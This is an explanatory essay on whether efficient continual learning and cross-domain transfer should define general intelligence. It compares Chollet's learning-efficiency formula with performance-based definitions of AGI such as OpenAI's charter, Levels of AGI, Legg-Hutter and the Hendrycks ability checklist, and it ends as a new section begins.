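# Efficient continual learning and cross-domain transfer as the test of general intelligence

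## What it means to learn efficiently, continually and across domains

In debates about artificial intelligence, general intelligence usually means the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't prepared for. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Some want to test how a system learns: how little practice it needs to learn a new skill, whether it retains the skill, and whether the skill helps it in other domains. Others look at what the system can do and consider how it learned irrelevant.

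Participants in this dispute often compare a learner driver with a language model. A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours at the wheel. She keeps improving after she passes the test, she does not forget how to ride a bicycle, and she can use most of what she has learned when she hires a van. By contrast, the developer of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, trains it on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, then freezes it and releases it. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls the result "a brilliant amnesiac". The model can go through a million conversations about tax law without getting any better at tax law.

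In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing favoured learning over programming. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains little mechanism and many blank sheets. In the 1990s the roboticist Sebastian Thrun studied lifelong learning, in which a machine meets one task after another, and asked whether the n-th task could be easier to learn than the first. The term "continual learning" dates from the same decade; Rish (2021), in *Continual Learning with Deep Architectures*, cites Mark Ring's 1997 paper on a system called CHILD.

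### How a language model comes by its abilities

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and a large model has many billions of weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and even a specialist would struggle to tell what a model was for from such numbers.

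The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program runs the network over a huge body of text and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the penalty is −ln p. A confident correct prediction therefore costs almost nothing (p = 0.99 gives 0.01), while a token that the network had all but ruled out costs a lot (p = 0.01 gives 4.6). The program then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would shrink the penalty and how steeply, and moves all of them one small step:

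new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty with respect to that weight

Over trillions of tokens, this makes the network very good at continuing text. It also takes most of the computing power and money spent on a model, according to Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works*.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares how such a model and its finished version respond to a user who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The pretrained model treats the message as a passage to continue, since nothing in its training has marked it as one side of a conversation. Developers change this with further training, first on curated examples of the behaviour they want and then with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The model produces several attempts,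 a scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. The scorer may be a person comparing two answers or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes how this works for coding. Unlike an apprentice, the model practises as a thousand copies that all work on the same missing feature, each in its own identical copy of the software.

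A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. To answer a user, the software runs the text through the network to get one token, appends that token to the text, and runs the network again. The text the network is working on is its context, and all adaptation during a conversation happens there. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* disputes the common impression that chatbots learn from their users, pointing out that praise for an answer is added to the context but doesn't change the weights. Once the context is gone, the model is exactly as it was before the conversation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the everyday example of someone who has written a paper with a model's help and must put that paper back into the context before the two can start on the follow-up.

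Products with a "memory" feature work within the same limits. They save text about the user in a separate store and insert parts of it into later contexts, sometimes clumsily. For example, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes answers to a question about fruit flies that end by explaining how the question relates to the user's job search.

Developers have several reasons for freezing their models. New training can wipe out old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Customers also want a system to keep working reliably. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart argues that trust in current AI depends on static weights, since a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Transformer notes that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist. Freezing a model also means that a safety institute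 can test the same version that will be released. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the validity of such tests depends on this separation between learning and use.

Companies do replace frozen models with newer ones. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on a research seminar in October 2025, describes retraining from scratch as the prevailing practice and calls it unsustainable. Another method, which takes less computation, is to continue training from the existing weights and mix some of the old data in with the new. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits Ibrahim and colleagues with matching full retraining this way in models of up to 10 billion weights. With either method, the learning usually happens at the company,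 between releases. Some start-ups are trying to shorten that interval. One of them, Trajectory, has a platform that collects feedback from a customer's application and uses it to retrain an openly available model, according to Inc. Russia.

### The terms of the comparison

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one guest plays a new card game competently after two rounds and another after ten, the first has learned it more sample-efficiently. But the first guest may have grown up playing bridge. A learner's priors are the knowledge and built-in assumptions it has before meeting a task, and a measure of sample efficiency means little unless we know them. A teenager learning to drive has many priors, such as knowing what a pedestrian is and that a child may run after a ball that has rolled into the road.

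Whether a language model counts as an efficient learner can depend on where we start measuring. A model starting from random weights needs vastly more text than any person ever gets, but once trained, it may pick up an invented notation from three examples in a conversation. The optimists' argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* depends on measuring from the start of a conversation: training is done once for billions of sessions, so what matters is how fast the model learns within a session.

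In-context learning means that a model adapts to material in its current input while its weights stay the same. A person does something similar when she uses the manual to run the washing machine in a holiday flat but needs the manual again the next summer.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. It is positive when the first task helps, as driving a car helps with driving a van, and negative when it hinders, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way at a junction out of habit. Going from car to van is also near transfer, because the two tasks are similar on the surface. Far transfer is between domains that have little in common on the surface, as it would be if chess lessons improved a child's mathematics.

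Continual learning means learning from a sequence of experiences during use, with lasting gains and without losing earlier abilities. A cook who learns new dishes every year and can still make her first ones is a continual learner. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* distinguishes it from transfer, multi-task and online learning. Transfer learning, as engineers use the phrase, reuses an old skill for a new task, whether or not the old skill survives. Multi-task learning trains on all the tasks at once, with all the data available. Online learning handles a stream of data, but for one unchanging task. In continual learning, the stream itself changes, and the learner usually cannot go back to earlier data.

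### Fast, lasting, reusable

Discussions of how machines learn often conflate three abilities that can be measured separately: learning quickly, retaining what was learned, and applying it in a new domain. Suppose a woman reaches a conversational level in Spanish in 300 hours, which measures her learning speed. She then reaches the same level in Italian in 200 hours, while a similar person who knows no Spanish needs 300. The 100-hour difference measures transfer. While she studies Italian, her score on a Spanish test falls from 80 to 72, and this 8-point drop measures forgetting. These results can vary independently. She could have learned Spanish in 150 hours and then forgotten all of it, or remembered all of it and still needed 300 hours to learn Italian.

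A chess program trained on millions of games against itself has retention without efficiency or transfer. It learned slowly by human standards, it will play just as well in ten years if somebody keeps the file, and its skill doesn't carry over to draughts. An LLM can learn a user's house style from one page and apply it to other kinds of documents, but it loses the style once the conversation is no longer in its context. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on a narrower task, can also give transfer without retention. An image classifier trained on everyday objects may need fairly few X-rays to become useful in a clinic, because edges and textures carry over, but it may then be worse at recognising everyday objects. People are uneven in these abilities too. A writer in Transformer passed calculus twelve years ago and expects she would fail it "spectacularly"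 today.

So a claim that machines cannot learn as people do needs to specify which ability it concerns, and researchers differ over which one deserves the effort. In a talk included in the seminar report by Kanan and colleagues, Christopher Kanan argued that the field should maximise retained competence and forward transfer (the help that earlier learning gives to later tasks) per unit of computing, and that minimising forgetting is the wrong goal. He reasoned that data is abundant and computing is scarce. That may well be right for a company with a data centre, but the driving comparison uses a different notion of efficiency, because there practice is scarce. At the same seminar, Martin Mundt questioned whether keeping everything is desirable. He discussed models trained on books spanning 250 years, during which language and society change and some knowledge goes out of date. A learner that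 only added knowledge and never discarded any would end up with contradictions.

### Continual learners and effective ones

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the first of six posts on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes whether an agent is a continual learner from how effective it is as one. The first question is more or less binary: an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. How effective it is depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and capabilities through those updates, and how well it avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before.

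Ordinary software passes the yes-or-no part. Social media feeds, which Transformer mentions as a rough existing example, adjust to each user's interests in real time. Nobody considers a feed generally intelligent, because it learns only what keeps people scrolling. The graded part requires much more. It covers transfer only indirectly, because an agent that can reuse old skills will need less practice to learn new ones.

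By this definition, a model that changes its own weights is a continual learner only if the changes persist. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an openly available model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. No replication was known by late November. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated and the model did not qualify as a continual learner.

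Under the LessWrong definition, an agent can also learn continually without any change to its weights. The updates can be anywhere in the agent, including its weights, context, memory bank, tools or harness, which is the software around the model that controls what goes into its context, what it can do and what it may store. A file of notes that a coding agent keeps from one job to the next therefore counts as an early form of continual learning. Very long contexts also count, though as a weaker form than weight changes that last indefinitely.

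Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) take a stricter view in *Language Models Need Sleep*, arguing that existing models lack the ability to effectively transfer what they learn in context into their long-term parameters. They propose a scheduled offline phase in which the model moves recent material into its weights and rehearses it on data it has generated. This is still a research method, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats its arrival in Google's products as uncertain. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* argues that notes and long contexts already provide some continual learning, but that some of it probably requires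 changes to the weights, because LLMs cope badly with large amounts of interrelated material in their context.

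## The case that intelligence is the efficiency of learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the fullest argument for judging machines by how they learn. It begins with two older definitions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined it as getting machines to do things that would take intelligence if a person did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, defined it as getting machines to do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. A chess computer meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, because its programmers prepared it to play chess.

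A person's skill at chess is evidence of general ability, because she had to learn the game, and the abilities she used would have helped her learn other subjects too. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine, which may have acquired the skill in a way no person could. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders learned from making it carried over to anything except similar board games.

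### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet says a developer can "buy" skill for a machine by supplying knowledge in advance. If a programmer writes an answer for every question a chatbot might get, the intelligence behind those answers is the programmer's, and the chatbot is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

The developer can also increase a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and meets each new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. More data never improves how the table judges similarity, so its ability to generalise stays the same. Yet it can reach any level of skill at any video game if the developer can generate enough play to fill it densely. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to such a table. OpenAI trained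 one of them, OpenAI Five, on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Chollet concludes that high skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, since prior knowledge or practice data could account for all of it, unless the task itself consists of learning many unfamiliar tasks. He accepts that skill is the right measure for someone who only wants a chess computer. But if the goal is a machine that can handle unforeseen situations, the measure has to account for what the learner knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how far the test differs from the practice.

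### The formula

To express this mathematically, Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. The learner, which he calls an intelligent system (IS), practises a task and then outputs a "skill program", a fixed piece of software that is tested on its own. For a game-playing neural network, the learner is the training procedure and the skill program is the finished network. A released LLM looks much like a skill program under this scheme, though a skill program can have some working memory.

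If the learner has to reach a skill level θ_T on each task T, its intelligence is:

I(IS, scope) = Avg over T in scope of ( ω_T · θ_T · Σ over C of ( P_C · GD(IS,T,C) / (P(IS,T) + E(IS,T,C)) ) )

The terms in the fraction come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given b as input, so it is small if b already contains most of the information in a.

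P(IS,T) stands for priors, the share of the shortest adequate solution that the learner contains before any practice. If the solution takes 100 bits to write from scratch and 40 bits with the untrained learner as a starting point, the priors are (100 − 40)/100 = 0.6. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so knowing unrelated facts, such as the capitals of Europe, barely lowers a learner's intelligence score.

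E(IS,T,C) is experience. For each step of practice, Chollet calculates how many bits the new data could cut from what remains of the solution, then adds up the steps and divides by the solution's full length. Noise and repetition of what the learner has already absorbed add nothing. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow one needs ninety more, he counts ten steps of experience for the quick learner and all hundred for the slow one.

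GD(IS,T,C) is generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much one would have to add to the simplest program that does perfectly on the practice examples to get a program that passes the test. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. During practice the learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The test then includes −0.1, which is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The learner's starting knowledge also counts as help in the formula, so a machine whose developer has built in the answers faces a difficulty near zero and gets a score near zero.

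C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback the learner goes through, and P_C is the probability of that curriculum (the formula also uses the letter P for another quantity). The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner to the required skill level, so a learner that reaches it half the time loses about half its credit. The scope is the set of tasks, and ω_T is the value the test's designer places on each task. A second version of the formula replaces the required level with the highest skill the learner can reach.

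### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose Ada and Bo learn a single task with a difficulty of 0.5, a value of 1 and a required skill level of 1. Both are sure to succeed, and each starts with priors of 10 units. Ada needs 90 units of experience and Bo needs 10.

Ada: 0.5 / (10 + 90) = 0.005

Bo: 0.5 / (10 + 10) = 0.025

They would get the same score on an exam, but Bo's score under the formula is five times higher. Whole units are a simplification, because the paper expresses priors and experience as fractions of the solution's length. If the solution is 100 units long, the scores become 0.5 and 2.5, and the ratio is still five.

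Cy is a program whose developer has built in 90 units of knowledge. It needs only 10 units of experience, as few as Bo, but at the same difficulty it scores 0.5 / (90 + 10) = 0.005, the same as Ada. With the full formula, Cy would score even lower because its built-in knowledge also lowers the difficulty.

Chollet's published formula measures how efficiently a system learns, but it doesn't measure whether the system retains or reuses what it learned on earlier tasks. For simplicity, he has the learner start each task with only its built-in priors. Someone who learned Spanish and then Italian would get no credit for using her Spanish and no penalty for forgetting it. Chollet says the framework extends readily to lifelong learning, and he does define a distance between two tasks, which is the share of the second task's solution that the first one's doesn't supply. The formula also counts only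 information, though he mentions computing time, energy and risk as other factors one could include.

### A fast learner instead of a finished expert

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the start-up SSI, holds a similar view without the mathematics. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He gives the example of a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He suspects that developers pick RL tasks with benchmarks in mind, which makes the models look better in tests than they are in use, like a student drilled for programming contests.

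Sutskever grants that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He infers that people have a better way of learning, beyond what they inherit. Part of it may be what RL researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In RL as he describes it, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she made a mistake, and a learner driver can tell she is driving badly without anyone scoring her. But he thinks a value function only speeds learning up, and he declined to discuss the deeper principle he has in mind. He called the gap in generalisation "super obvious" but offered no measurement of it.

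He says the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) arose as a reaction to narrow programs that could play chess and do nothing else, and came to suggest a finished mind that can already do everything. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", who knows little and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Releasing the system would then include a period of trial and error on the job.

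In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) applies the criterion of learning efficiency to jobs. AI companies pay for training environments in which models practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't have to practice with every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

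Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work recently included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because the model would have to learn how that particular lab prepares its slides, and the next small task would need another training pipeline. He adds that a working day contains a hundred things that call for judgement and context.

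Patel discusses the reply that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. The concession weakens his dilemma, because even a good learner can benefit from preparation, which is why people go to school before they start work. His argument then depends on how much of a job nobody can prepare for, and he gives an anecdote about this but no figure. He also doubts that automated AI researchers will solve the problem, since he finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that has it. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive gradually.

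### Where the experience comes from

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, cares about where a learner's experience comes from as well as how much of it there is. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites him and David Silver on the worry that models which never interact with their environment cannot learn anything beyond what people already know. A model trained on text can read that cups break, while a child can find out by pushing one off the table and then try a plastic one. A learner that got all its material from other people could therefore be very efficient in Chollet's sense and still fall short of what Sutton wants.

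Dupoux and colleagues want machines to learn both by watching and by acting. They argue that AI developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts, who select the data, decide the order of training and check the results. The machine cannot choose what to learn from, switch between ways of learning, or track its own performance. They propose a design with three parts, called A, B and M.

System A learns from observation. For example, six-month-old babies can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. This kind of learning works well with large amounts of data, but it provides no way to choose what to observe next and is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences.

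System B learns from action, as a toddler does when learning to walk. It searches for the behavior that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its full value. Learning by action can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it takes an enormous number of attempts and needs a well-defined reward.

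Systems A and B can help each other. A can predict the results of actions, so that B can plan instead of acting by trial and error. B can turn the head or pick up objects to provide the data A learns most from. System M, the controller, monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to determine when to watch, act or replay memories. For an LLM, human engineers make these decisions beforehand, and pretraining plays the role of A while RL plays the role of B.

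Dupoux and colleagues would use simulated evolution to find a good controller, which would be fixed at "birth". They would give a learner a starting design, let it learn through a whole simulated life, score that life, and adjust the design. Because each life provides only one data point, the search would need millions of lives. The researchers call their proposal a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

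Some of the tests they suggest are close to Chollet's idea, such as how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's command of a language. But a machine produced by millions of simulated lives would start with a lot of built-in knowledge. Counting attempts would measure how fast it learns without accounting for that knowledge, whereas Chollet's formula at least has a term for it.

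### Adaptability without generality

LeCun also co-authored *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which gives up the word "general". The paper proposes aiming for a system that can adapt to outdo people at anything they do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot do. It would measure the system by how quickly it learns new skills.

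They argue that people are specialised in what mattered for survival rather than general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is no match for a computer, and a program that beats him isn't particularly hard to write. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They expect a system that only predicts protein structures to beat one that also has to fold laundry, both because of this theorem and because a system with many tasks has to divide limited resources among them.

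Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer if the criterion is efficiency, because such a measure rules out unlimited time and data. Their use of the theorem is weaker, because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and Chollet points out that the problems our universe presents are far from an even mixture.

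Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's. They claim it is easier to assess than definitions based on performance, which require an ever-growing list of tests. But someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure learning speed. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict these to tasks with "utility", a word they don't define. Speed alone also has the weakness Chollet warned about, because a developer can increase it by building in knowledge. This isn't a problem for an engineer who only wants systems that adapt fast, and the paper recommends strong built-in assumptions about the world.

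### Whether anyone can calculate it

No computer can calculate the terms of Chollet's formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. The logician Yuri Gurevich notes in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

He also finds a fault in Chollet's generalisation difficulty, which divides one program length by another. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but it can greatly change the ratio between two lengths. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01, which is nearly trivial. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the same task has a difficulty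 of almost 1, which is the maximum.

Such a language is contrived, and Gurevich grants that people could in principle agree on a sensible language, but the terms would still be uncomputable. He concludes that the mathematics works better as inspiration than as a foundation, and that the informal idea doesn't depend on the mathematics. Chollet himself wrote of using a computable approximation.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, built a computable alternative, the g-index. The system under test reads a task in English and writes a program as a diagram of connected blocks. A scoring function compares the diagram with a reference solution without running it. The method estimates a task's difficulty from its distance to the nearest tasks in the training set. The g-index can only be calculated for tasks that the block language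 can express, and a correct program with an unusual structure can lose marks. The method restricts the available blocks to make this rarer.

### Whose tasks count

Even with perfect calculation, the result would depend on the choice of tasks. For example, one learner might score 0.025 on finding routes across a map and 0.005 on puzzles in four dimensions, while another has the opposite scores. If the tester gives the map tasks a weight of 0.9 and the puzzles 0.1, the first learner's weighted total is 0.023 and the second's is 0.007. Swapping the weights would reverse these totals.

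People's abilities are uneven in this way. Chollet cites experiments in which people find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules when the goal is the longest route. People also solve two-dimensional puzzles easily, three-dimensional ones with difficulty, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

Chollet accepts that intelligence in his sense is always relative to a scope and that the value of a scope is subjective. He chooses human tasks because they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. Goldfeder and colleagues think this ties the field to human limits. Either choice is defensible, but a score then measures how efficiently a system learns tasks of a certain kind, and two systems are comparable only if both can learn the same tasks to the same level. In his reply to Gurevich, the computer scientist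 Leslie Valiant questioned more broadly which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model captures, given how loosely people use the word "intelligence".

### Counting what a learner already knows

The priors are the hardest term to measure, and an error in them can outweigh the other terms. If Ada and Bo had each started with 1,000 units of relevant knowledge instead of 10, their scores would be 0.5/1,090 and 0.5/1,010, and Bo's fivefold lead would shrink to 8%.

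It is unclear which of a learner's built-in advantages a test should control for. Chollet distinguishes reflexes, knowledge of the world, and assumptions about how to learn. He says that a test should control for the knowledge but not for the assumptions about learning, because they are part of the intelligence being measured. In a footnote he admits that the boundary is subjective, since the brain's machinery for navigation could go on either side. Pretraining poses the same problem on a much larger scale, because it gives an LLM both facts and the ability to learn in context. Critics can argue that a test should control for that ability because it came from the developer's data, while admirers can count it as part of the LLM's intelligence.

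Measures that don't count knowledge have a similar weakness. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures how far a system can reconfigure itself without a person choosing its settings. The paper acknowledges that a developer could game this metric by fixing those settings as constants during training.

Chollet recommends controlling for priors by comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He would base the test on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that people seem to be born with. These assumptions cover objects (they hold together and don't vanish), agents (they pursue goals), small numbers, and basic geometry. He says the test should avoid words, arrows, cats, and anything else a person has to learn about. His puzzle benchmark, ARC, follows this plan.

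When two learners share the same priors, face the same difficulty and reach the same skill level, we can rank them without knowing how large their priors are. The one that needed less experience ranks higher. If Bo needed less experience than Ada, Bo ranks higher whether their shared starting knowledge is 10 units or 1,000, and only the size of the lead changes. The ranking therefore still works for comparing people, or programs that developers have built from the same starting point.

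Chollet's approach is less useful for comparing people with LLMs. Psychologists are not certain which assumptions are innate. Chollet also wants developers to build those assumptions into their machines, which is in tension with Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to outperform those that rely on domain knowledge. And by Chollet's own rule, nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors, which an LLM clearly has.

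The formula hardly penalises knowledge that has no bearing on the puzzles, so the extra knowledge is arguably harmless. This no longer holds once a developer trains the model on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet therefore also requires that the developers have never seen the test tasks and that nobody can produce practice material at will. Test organisers can keep tasks secret, but they have less control over what a company generates for its own training. A high score from an LLM would then show that it can solve new puzzles from a few examples, but not how much it had practised on similar ones.

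## The case that performance counts, however it was acquired

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how much a system has practised. A woman who wants her tax return checked needs the errors found, and it doesn't help her to know that an accountant learned the rules from less material than the software did. Chollet accepts this for people who only want a chess computer. Others think it's true of general intelligence too, and several of the best-known definitions of AGI leave out how the system learned.

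### Definitions by result

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that had to read everything ever written to reach that level would still qualify. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the charter doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work has to be, how much supervision is allowed, or what cost is acceptable. Money can also be a poor proxy for intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

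Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates what a system can do and disregards the process behind it. It has one scale for performance and another for the range of tasks a system can handle. A "Competent AGI" has to at least match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework placed the leading language models at the time one level lower, at "Emerging AGI". Learning new skills is among the tasks, so a system that couldn't learn would be rated lower, but the amount of data used to train a system doesn't affect its rating.

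Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. They measure how well an agent achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of ( 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ) )

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so this formula, like Chollet's, cannot be calculated exactly. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million.

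Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for experience, but slow learning still reduces an agent's reward. In a game of 100 rounds, for example, each correct move might earn 0.01, and an agent might earn nothing until it has worked out the rule. An agent that needs 10 rounds to work it out would earn 0.90, and one that needs 60 would earn 0.40. A program whose developer had built in the rule would earn 1.00. Chollet would mark that program down for its built-in knowledge, while Legg and Hutter would rank it first. A developer can't build in answers for every environment, because there are infinitely many, but could get a good share of the total score by preparing for the simplest ones.

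The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is a checklist of human cognitive abilities.

| Definition | What it measures | Does learning speed count? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at most economically valuable work, compared with people | No | OpenAI; some surveys and forecasts use similar definitions |
| Levels of AGI | How well a system performs compared with skilled adults, and over how many kinds of task | No, though the ability to learn new skills is one of the tasks | Researchers at Google DeepMind |
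| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Indirectly, because slow learners lose reward | Legg and Hutter |
| Checklist of abilities | Ten human cognitive abilities, equally weighted | Partly, through tests of memory and of working out rules; the data used in training doesn't count | Hendrycks and colleagues |

### Ten abilities and a zero

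Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of ability tests by looking at which scores tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The researchers specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand.

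| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the odds of a six among several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
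| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
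| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the newest model with a published score is from 2025.

Long-term memory storage means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. In other sample tasks, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw yesterday, or format a balance sheet to a standard the team discussed earlier in the week. Two smaller items also test learning during use. Induction, which means finding the rule behind some examples, is worth 4 points, and sorting cards by an unstated rule with only simple feedback is worth 1. Together with memory storage, these items make up 15 of the 100 points, and GPT-5 scored 2 of those 15.

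A model can work around its missing memory by keeping everything in a very long context or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth, which makes their checklist less of a pure performance test than it first appears. If a model with a file of notes reliably came up with the right name, someone who judged only performance would award the points wherever the name was stored, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the system has the underlying ability. They also object on practical grounds that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material. This is a prediction about performance that both sides could test.

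Storing facts is also easier than learning from them. The blog essay *Continual Learning* makes this distinction in discussing the checklist, with the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A good external memory would fix that, but the robot might still not get better at keeping plants alive. A future model could therefore earn most of the memory points without being a continual learner in the full sense. The essay also argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, because an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extrapolate. But two models scored on a coarse scale are weak evidence that there is no trend, and the essay notes that the paper gives little detail on how the researchers scored each ability.

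The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, yet they add the scores, so a zero in one area lowers the total by only 10 points. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 zero overall. They acknowledge that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

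### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

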